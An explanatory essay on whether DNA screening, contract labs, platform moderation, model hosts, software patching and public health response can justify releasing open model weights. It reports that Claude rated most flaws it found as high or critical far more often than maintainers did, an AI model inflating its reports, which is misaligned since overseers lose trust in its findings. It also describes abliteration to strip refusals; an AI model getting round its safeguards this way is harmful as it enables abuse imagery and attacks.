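Automation may let people avoid much of the manual work. Contract research organizations run experiments for paying customers, and some now use robots to do it. Ginkgo Bioworks launched its Cloud Lab in March 2026 with an AI agent that takes a protocol written in plain language and quotes a price for running it on the company's machines, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a robot that assembled DNA correctly using scripts from an OpenAI model, and another system that grew cells about as well as people do.

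AI still plays a small part in laboratory work. R&D World cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which only 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab, where people handle biological samples.

Someone also has to decide what the robots should do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and compared each agent's choice of next step with the laboratory's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The grading may be harsh, because an agent could lose marks for a sensible choice that the laboratory didn't make. *LabBench* also found that one-sentence hints brought out knowledge the agents already had, so this weakness may not last long.

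When a company owns the laboratory robots, automation also gives someone control over a barrier that nobody maintained before. The company can ask who the customer is, read the protocol and refuse the job. No outsider can do this when users own the equipment.

Contract and automated laboratories mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check customers. Laws on listed pathogens and exports apply to them, but much of their work falls outside those laws. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that Sentinel Bio was starting a program to secure these services, along with supplies of live pathogens and plasmids, the small loops of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. Sentinel Bio is also looking for ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. These efforts are at a much earlier stage than DNA screening. A developer that wants to count on these laboratories would have to ask each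 of the main operators what it checks.

### Detection and response

Health agencies act after every other defense has failed, so they can reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

Early detection of a contagious disease can greatly reduce how many people are infected before officials respond. If infections double every four days, noticing the outbreak 12 days sooner means officials can begin responding when one eighth as many people have been infected (2³ = 8). The Belfer Center (2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and examines why they failed.

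Vaccines and drugs reduce deaths, but new ones take time to develop. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, received their first authorizations about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Surveillance helps less in a chemical attack, because the chemicals can injure people within minutes and the injuries don't spread from person to person.

Attribution, or tracing who was responsible for an attack, can take years. The FBI took almost seven to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory body, finds that attribution has improved since 2001 but that the United States still isn't fully ready to identify the next attacker, according to a summary of its paper in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The commission also warns that AI could help design agents that escape current tracing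 methods, though it expects AI to help investigators as well.

Funding is a long-standing weakness in the United States. According to an analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but Congress hasn't fully funded any of these plans and no administration has fully carried one out. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called in July for investments including disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and attribution.

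Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, part of a £165 million national initiative, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab will also work on new medicines and on preventing AI from helping anyone build a weapon, so only part of this money is likely to improve the response to an outbreak. A developer releasing weights worldwide also has to consider countries with far less to spend.

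### RAND's four layers

The nine mitigations in RAND's August 2026 strategy belong to the four layers of defense that Steph Guerra described in her interview with RAND. Publishing a model's weights affects some layers much more than others.

| Layer | What is left after a developer publishes the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Managing access to information | Filtering of training data before release; other people's limits on sensitive data and tools |
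| Keeping materials from attackers | DNA screening and controls on pathogens and chemicals |
| Detecting misuse early | Reports from suppliers, laboratories and the public; no monitoring of privately run copies |
| Responding to an attack and tracing it | Health agencies and investigators |

Guerra said that all four layers are necessary because defenders should assume people can get around any single measure. After an open-weight release, protection depends more on material controls and the response to an attack, although the release does not strengthen either.

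Guerra thinks a model's own safeguards might stop lone attackers, so losing those safeguards matters most for this group. The risk of being identified does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or doesn't care about being caught. For such an attacker, a release argument depends mainly on controls over materials and laboratory services.

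## Moderation by platforms and model hosts

For models that generate images, video, voices or text, the later-barrier argument relies on the platforms that carry their output rather than on DNA suppliers. On this view, a fake video or altered photograph does its damage when other people see it, and most people see such things on a few large platforms whose moderators can take them down. The developer can therefore publish the weights and leave the platforms to limit the damage.

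Moderation works only if the content reaches a place where someone moderates it, and the moderators recognize it and act before it has done much harm. New images are harder to catch than copies of old ones. A platform can store a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of an abusive image and block later uploads that match it. A newly generated image matches nothing on the list, so a person or a classifier has to judge it the first time it appears. Watermarks would help, but Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the software host GitHub, notes that anyone running an open model can leave out the watermarking step. It found no robust method for watermarking text from open or closed models.

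### Five chances to stop one image

Suppose a man uploads an ordinary photograph of his former partner to an app that turns it into a nude picture. The app runs an open-weight image model that someone adapted for the purpose and shared on a hosting site. He pays for the service, then posts the picture on social media, and a search engine indexes the page. The app company, the model host, the payment processor, the social media platform and the search engine could each have intervened.

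| Holder | What it can see | What it can do | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model host | The adapted model, its description and the uploader's account | Remove the model, hide it from search or suspend the uploader | Copies that people have already downloaded, and everything they make with them |
| Generating app | The photograph, the request and the result | Block the request or ban the user | Very little, but an app built for this purpose has no reason to block anything |
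| Social platform | The post, the account and any complaints | Remove the post and matching copies; reject the app's advertisements | Private and encrypted sharing, and views before removal |
| Search engine | Public pages | Drop the page from its results | The page itself, which stays online |
| Payment company | The app's business account and the payment | Stop serving the app | The picture, and any tool that is free or takes cryptocurrency |

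The model host acts earliest, but it can monitor how a model is used only if it runs the model on its own servers. Its penalties depend on user accounts, as the Partnership on AI points out, so they affect people who upload models more than people who download them.

The Partnership on AI suggests that hosts could review a model's documentation before accepting it. It acknowledges that this would slow down developers who update their work often and might make the host look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. The review would also work best when people describe their models honestly.

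Social platforms can help prevent illegal images from being generated, as well as delete them afterward. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, found companion sites that offered explicit chats with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that members of the public had reached these sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media. Stricter checks on advertisers would have kept some of those visitors from reaching the sites.

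Payment companies can hurt a commercial app, but much of the worst activity isn't commercial. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes dark web forums where people mostly share AI-generated abuse imagery for free and gain a reputation for it, while sellers advertise on the ordinary web.

### How many altered models the hosts carry

Stephen Casper, who led the paper *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, said in the late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would bring up some 7,000 models that people had deliberately altered to remove the safeguards. The figure has been widely repeated. Abliteration is a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

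Abliteration has become more popular. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Casper's search included a second term, so his higher total doesn't mean that the number has fallen since his talk.

Neither figure measures harm. A keyword search can count repackaged copies of the same model separately, and it misses models whose names don't contain the keyword. Some people also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face itself found when closed models' guardrails hindered its forensic work. But the counts do show that the main host allows thousands of models whose safeguards someone has openly removed, so a developer can't assume that hosts will keep altered versions of its model out of circulation.

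Hosts could search more thoroughly for altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how cybercriminals use uncensored language models, looked for these models by mapping how models on sites like Hugging Face descend from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression. A host could use a similar map to find altered models whose names don't show that they were altered, though it would still have to decide which ones to remove.

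### Abuse imagery made with open models

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They came from 491 reports, up from 193 the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation's analysts noticed that several open-source video models came out that year and immediately became popular with offenders.

The rise in videos overstates the growth of the overall problem. The foundation assessed 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 in 2024 and roughly 15% more in 2025. Still images must have fallen by about a third. Part of the rise in videos is therefore a move from still images to video, as the foundation's analysts suspected. The foundation cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

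Other features of the data make the problem look smaller than it is. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, and the best fakes are hard to tell from photographs. Offenders also keep models on their own devices and exchange material over encrypted networks that the foundation can't observe. The figures show that the imagery exists in large quantities and is becoming more realistic, but they can't show the total or the share that came from open models.

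The evidence connecting it to open models comes mainly from offenders' discussions that analysts have seen. The foundation calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. Some dark web forums ban members who try to use cloud services for this purpose, since a company might keep records and identify them. A developer gives up this kind of monitoring when it publishes weights, and offenders' efforts to avoid it are good evidence that it deters at least the more careful ones.

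Keeping a model closed protects people only if its owner restricts harmful uses. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a study, reported by *The Guardian* in January 2026, which found that Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. That is far more than the foundation's entire count, but the two figures measure very different things, and most sexualized images of adults would not be criminal under the laws the foundation applies. Grok was also easier to use than an open model that people have to install themselves.

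For this harm, an image model's developer has to do most of its prevention work before release. The Partnership on AI recommends removing abuse imagery from the training data and keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, so the model is less able to combine the two. Filtering can't stop offenders from training the model further on material they already have, and the foundation has seen them do this with images of known victims. Casper and colleagues also find that filtering works better against technical knowledge, such as a whole field of science, than against simpler tendencies like toxicity. Their evidence comes mostly from language models, but it gives an image developer little reason to expect filtering alone to be enough.

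### Which harms pass through a moderator

The argument for relying on platforms is strongest for disinformation. A fabricated video of a candidate achieves little if only ten people see it, and platforms decide what to recommend to millions. They can reduce its audience without deleting it by ranking it lower or adding a label. Moderators may still be too slow if someone posts the video the night before an election.

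Platforms can do much less about what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit that dishonest people get once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. Removing fake videos doesn't restore confidence in real ones, so someone caught on a genuine recording can still claim that AI produced it. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that defendants could try this in abuse cases, especially in countries that treat synthetic imagery differently from photographs.

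Abusive imagery can cause harm before anyone posts it, or even if no one ever does. Offenders make new pictures of people who were photographed being abused years ago, and survivors describe knowing that this could be happening as a continuing violation. Police have to work out whether the child in a picture is real and in danger, which delays help for children who are. Research by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, cited by the foundation, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Classmates may have shared many of those pictures in private messages.

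Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 altered images never reach a moderated platform, and that platforms remove 90% of the other 60. They remove 54 images, so the pass-through rate is 46%. Even if platforms removed every altered image posted to them, the rate would still be 40%. This calculation overstates how much platforms help, because it counts an image as stopped even if thousands of people saw it before it was removed.

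Extortion may never involve a moderator, because the threat works while the picture is not yet public, and a victim who pays or obeys may keep it that way. Girls have told the Internet Watch Foundation that extortionists used AI to make them appear naked, and that they were terrified their parents or friends would see the result. In the United Kingdom, 21% of reports to Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, involved digitally altered content. The service helps most when a young person is willing to tell someone, but extortionists try to prevent that.

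Much fraud also happens in private, such as on telephone calls that use a cloned voice, which no platform reviews. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* notes that criminals increasingly run their services on uncensored models, which no AI company monitors either. But some scams begin with public advertisements. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on whether to act against advertising practices that may help impersonation scams spread, according to the news service Newsroom America. A platform that rejected advertisements for these scams could prevent some frauds, regardless of how the scammer wrote the script.

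A developer that publishes a general-purpose image or voice model enables disinformation, extortion and private abuse. Good moderation might justify the developer's claim about disinformation, but it needs separate evidence about the other two, where banks and the police matter more than platforms.

### The duty to remove images

Moderation is more dependable when the law requires it. The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms in the United States to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that a platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. The FTC can seek fines of up to $53,088 per violation.

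The FTC began enforcing the duty immediately. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites, and it runs a site where people can report a platform that hasn't acted after 48 hours, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. These reports will show some failures, but they can't be used to calculate a removal rate because they don't show how many requests platforms handled properly. The 48-hour limit is a legal deadline, and developers shouldn't present it in a release argument as a measurement of how quickly platforms act.

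Under the act, a platform also does not have to remove a picture until the victim finds it, tells the platform where it is and signs a written request. If someone posts a picture on Friday, the victim finds and reports it on Monday and the platform removes it on Wednesday, the platform has complied, even though the picture was up for five days. A platform could also cut back its own searches for abuse and still comply, as long as it answered every request on time.

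Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson urged platforms to consider using hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, and sharing the hashes with two organizations that help victims. Sharing them could help other platforms block an image that one platform has removed. His request goes beyond the text of the law.

The duty covers services that mainly carry user-generated material or that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The duty applies to pictures and videos, so it doesn't require a model host to remove a model that someone has adapted to produce them.

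The act also makes it a crime to publish such images or threaten to publish them, so it covers some harms that moderators miss. The maximum sentence for threatening an adult with an AI-generated image is 18 months, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect*. This may deter a former partner or a classmate, but it is less likely to deter an extortionist in another country. The act also defines forgery narrowly. According to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), a reasonable viewer must be unable to tell the image from an authentic picture, so a crude fake that humiliates someone may not count.

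The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. However, the Internet Watch Foundation points out that the AI Act isn't criminal law. When the foundation reviewed the rules in March 2026, national criminal laws on AI-generated abuse imagery still differed, and governments were negotiating a directive to align them. The governments' version would have exempted some material kept for personal use, the use moderators are least able to detect.

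British law already prohibits making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse imagery. A bill that was close to passing in March 2026 would also make it a crime to possess or supply a model designed to produce such imagery. That offence would be more useful against open weights than a duty to remove pictures, because the police could act on the model itself. The United States had no equivalent federal law at the time, and a US district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated abuse imagery, though not its production.

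Minnesota has tried to ban tools that digitally undress people, and xAI has sued to block the law. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt condemned the tools in July 2026 but argued that the law was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Until the courts decide, a developer can't assume that state law will keep such tools off the market.

### What hosts have promised

The Partnership on AI's report contains the most detailed account of who could act after an open release. Workshop participants considered 15 measures and marked which of four groups should have the main responsibility for each: model developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and app developers. They gave hosting services the main responsibility for moderating the models they carry, and shared responsibility for penalizing users who break the rules, receiving incident reports and deciding when to withdraw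 a model.

The map records what participants thought each group should do. It is presented as an initial consensus and contains no commitments from the companies involved. The accompanying discussion mentions social media platforms, but the map has no column for them. A developer could use the map to list the companies it needs to contact, but the map does not prove that they will act. The Partnership on AI itself warns that with so many companies involved, responsibilities can be missed.

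Even a host with good policies can change owners. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that more than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models, and it promised to keep the site open to every model builder. It also said its engineering could help improve safety on the platform, but it made no specific promise about moderation or altered models.

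The sale had not gone through by early December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. That question concerns competition, but it also matters for moderation, because if one site distributes most open models, its owner's policy on altered versions affects every developer that publishes there. A developer writing a release argument in 2026 can't know whether Nvidia would invest more in moderation than Hugging Face could afford or decide that strict rules would drive users away.

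Governments could legally require hosts to restrict models. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. Critics reply that people around the world copy new weights within minutes, so a ban would mostly affect law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that the ban would push dangerous models underground, where fewer people would look for them.

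He is probably right about casual users. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is likely to use whatever app is easiest to find, and fewer such apps would exist if hosts and cloud companies refused to supply them. But the offenders the Internet Watch Foundation monitors already trade models among themselves. On a single dark web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 models for producing abuse imagery, and no hosting site could have removed them.

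## Software patching and the defenders' head start

A software flaw is useless to an attacker on a machine whose owner has installed the fix, whereas nobody can make an abusive image harmless after it has spread. This gives developers another way to justify publishing a model that is good at hacking. If defenders can use the same ability first, they can repair the flaws it exposes, and attackers will have fewer to exploit when open weights are released later. The defenders' head start is the time between their first access to an ability and its release in open-weight models. Relying on this head start is a form of the adaptation argument.

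### From disclosing flaws to publishing models

Security researchers have long given defenders time through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the usual wait is 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if the maintainer produces one sooner.

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but in 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of publishing AI research. Publishing a model that finds flaws also differs from disclosing a single flaw. No one has a complete list of what the model will find, so defenders can reduce the number of flaws without knowing when they have fixed them all.

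In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that once someone has built a model with a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so efforts to stop that ability from spreading become more invasive and less effective. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access slightly and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, then use the time for large defensive projects.

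Toner's argument offers only limited support for any particular release. She values the existing delay before open models catch up, and she warns that defenders may not finish in time or that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A developer can cite her to argue that release will eventually be acceptable, but still has to show that defenders have already done enough of the work.

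For the head start to protect people, events have to happen in roughly this order:

1. A closed model becomes good at finding flaws.
2. Its developer gives selected defenders access.
3. The defenders find flaws and report them to maintainers.
4. Maintainers write and release fixes.
5. Users install the fixes.
6. Someone publishes weights with a comparable ability.

If the weights come out before users install the fixes, attackers can look for the same flaws while they are still open.

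### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the defenders' head start in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

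The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the long exercise than a closed model released seven months before it, so its lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the head start seems to be shrinking.

The estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has recorded. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2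 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Three months after Mythos Preview appeared, the strongest open model tested was still well behind, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

### Comparing the head start with patching time

Suppose, for illustration, that fixes are ready on the first day of a four-month head start, and that users patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. A quarter of systems are still unpatched when the open weights arrive (½ × ½). If it takes users four months to patch half, then half are unpatched. The general formula is:

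share unpatched = ½^(time available for installing ÷ time users take to patch half)

Time that maintainers spend writing a fix comes out of the head start. The table uses both ends of AISI's range.

| Head start | Time to write the fix | Unpatched if users patch half every two months | Unpatched if users patch half every four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | None | 25% | 50% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 50% | 71% |
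| 7 months | None | 9% | 30% |
| 7 months | 2 months | 18% | 42% |

The formula assumes that every system eventually gets the fix. Many devices never do, because the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or the owner has forgotten the device exists. If a tenth of systems never get the fix, the 25% in the first row becomes about 33% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), and no head start would bring it below 10%.

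With 25% of systems still unpatched, some people are also much better protected than others. Patching may frustrate an attacker who wants to break into one particular hospital, but a criminal who will accept any victim can look for the systems that remain vulnerable.

### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic kept from the general public. By 22 May Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for roughly 150 more organizations,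 including some in power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Its progress there is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
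| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed roughly tripled. Some of the flaws in the November column were only days old, so 12% understates the share that maintainers will eventually fix. Flaws reported by 22 May had more time to be fixed, but even if all 629 fixes had gone to them, 61% would have had no known fix more than five months later, well past the usual 90 days. By then defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for almost seven months, the upper end of AISI's range.

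But not all of the backlog is dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it may have missed fixes that maintainers released quietly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examines the reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws and rated six as low in severity. The other nine were awaiting assessment. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

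VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, using Anthropic's itemized ledger instead of its dashboard. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of the models' candidate findings, but most of those have never reached a maintainer, so the comparison makes maintainers look slower than they are. The 217 fixes are 4% of reported flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withholds details others need to check its claims. Anthropic reasonably says that publishing details of unfixed flaws would put users at risk, but outsiders still can't tell which count is right.

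VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This suggests most of the flaws aren't attractive targets now. The finding is weaker evidence about what would happen after an open release, because few attackers have had a model as good as Mythos Preview.

### How long a fix takes

In May Anthropic wrote that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average can only include flaws they had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. It also excludes the time users take to install the patch, and the dashboard counts fixes when maintainers release them, whether or not users have installed them.

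OpenAI's effort to help defenders produced a slower example. The company's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month campaign to repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) gives the timeline. The PHP Foundation had known of an underlying weakness since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Researchers began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and showed on 11 August that an attacker could exploit the weakness. Because the fix required major changes to PHP's core, it took another ten weeks and came out on 21 October.

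If a fix took ten weeks, a four-month head start would leave users about seven weeks to install it. PHP 8.1 and older versions will not get an official fix, so their users have to move to a newer version.

The maintainers had planned to release the fix on 22 October but released it sooner after someone disclosed the flaws early. That day, the EU's computer emergency team warned that early versions of working attacks were already circulating, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents make such leaks more dangerous because they can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A fix can also be such a clue, so as models improve, users have less time to install it safely, even before open-weight models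 of comparable ability are released.

### The people who write and install fixes

Open-source patches are delayed largely because too few people maintain the software. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. A university teacher maintains the main time-zone file for Linux systems without pay. In September 2025, Nick Wellnhofer stepped down as maintainer of libxml2, which many applications use to read data, after years of work for little income. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they can't keep up.

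Businesses that fix their own code work much faster than projects that rely on volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. They had paid staff and didn't need to persuade a volunteer to accept a change. The head-start argument for release is therefore much stronger for a browser whose maker can update it automatically than for an old website or a device built on a volunteer's code.

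More money and coordination could help. Anthropic is supporting an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort through vulnerability reports. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, for organizations with few security resources. The US government has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). But neither access to a model nor a shared list of flaws gives maintainers time to review fixes or ensures that the owners of neglected servers install them.

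Fear of legal penalties gives some companies a reason to patch promptly, and the White House's AI task force has proposed relaxing those penalties. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that in November 2026 the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies if AI-powered attacks had overwhelmed their defenses. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the relief would last 12 months and could be extended. It says the aim is to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, so the two accounts differ on whom the proposal is meant to help.

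The proposal could help defenders if companies that no longer fear punishment tell others how attackers got in. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that the 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December. But relief for every victim would also weaken the incentive to install fixes, and that effect would last longer than the head start AISI measured. Regulators could avoid this by limiting the relief to companies that had kept their software up to date.

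### Why biology is different

A maintainer can copy a software fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, but even if a model helps researchers understand a virus, someone still has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and give it to each person. Toner's suggestions for biology include broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, all of which would take far longer to put in place than most software fixes.

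The closest thing to a patch in biology has been the 2025 update to DNA screening programs. The update was possible because this defense is software, but it helps only at suppliers that screen. A head start of four to seven months might be enough to patch a browser, but it is too short for most biological defenses.

### Who decides when the head start ends

The developer of a closed model decides which defenders get early access, but it doesn't control how long their advantage lasts, which depends on when another developer matches the model and publishes the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the current period a "defender's window" and describes the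 advantage as potentially temporary.

An open-weight developer whose model would be the first of its class has the most control over the defenders' head start, because its release would end that head start for everyone. It could give the model to maintainers first and publish the weights only after maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws and most users had installed the fixes. The UK AI Security Institute similarly suggests that a developer release a system in stages and monitor its effects at each stage before publishing the weights. A second developer has less reason to wait, since attackers can already use the first model.

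The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading American companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. A known date would help maintainers plan, but they might not be ready by then. The evaluators could check how many vulnerable systems still lacked fixes and postpone the release if there were too many. The agreement would not bind Chinese developers, so they could still end the head start sooner.

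## When a developer may count on a safeguard nobody has promised

The companies, agencies and volunteers who run outside defenses have promised AI developers nothing. A defender of open release can argue that everyone relies on protection they haven't been promised. For example, a restaurant owner who installs a gas stove has no contract with the fire brigade, but nobody thinks the owner is reckless for assuming that firefighters would come.

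The restaurant owner has good reasons to count on the fire brigade, though, and a developer may not have similar reasons to count on a safeguard. Firefighting is a public duty, so a brigade can't stop answering calls because they cost too much. The owner can rely on the brigade even if it owes no duty to him in particular. American courts have often held that the police have no general duty to protect any one individual, yet people sensibly rely on them because officials would come under heavy pressure if the police stopped responding. A brigade also answers calls every week, so a town knows roughly how long its engines take to arrive.

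Some outside defenses share these features. Health agencies and the officials who license work with pathogens have public duties much like a fire brigade's, while most DNA suppliers and volunteer maintainers don't. Software vendors release fixes constantly, so anyone can see how they perform. But there is no known attack using synthetic DNA, so screening DNA orders has almost no record against the people it is most important to stop.

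Whether a developer may count on a safeguard also depends on how much work the release adds for the defenders. A town plans its fire brigade around the buildings it has, so a restaurant owner can reasonably rely on it. Someone who opens a fireworks factory there can't cite the brigade's good record with kitchen fires, because the factory changes what the brigade has to handle. A developer whose model triples the number of capable attackers is in the factory owner's position, while one whose model adds very little is closer to the restaurant owner.

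### How engineers decide which safeguards to count

Process safety engineers, who try to prevent explosions and toxic leaks at chemical plants, have rules about which safeguards they may count when calculating risk. In a layers of protection analysis, the engineer takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it happens, and multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails. Only safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers may be included. *Rules for Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, from The Petro Solutions, defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario regardless of what started it or what the other layers do.

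Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says a safeguard must at minimum be effective, independent and auditable. *Protection Layers*, a training page on plant instrumentation, also requires it to be dependable and designed for the specific risk. Engineers commonly count a safeguard only if it fails no more than one time in ten. The DNA screening in the earlier example would not qualify, because its pass-through rate was 28%.

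Requiring a safeguard to be independent of the first event is a demanding test for a release argument. When publishing a model starts the scenario, a safeguard that the model weakens isn't independent. For instance, a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also overwhelm maintainers with reports, which slows patching just as attackers get better.

Primatech adds that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another. DNA screening may qualify when the attacker has to order a virus's genes, but it does not stop someone who steals a live sample. A developer therefore has to assess each defense separately for each route to harm.

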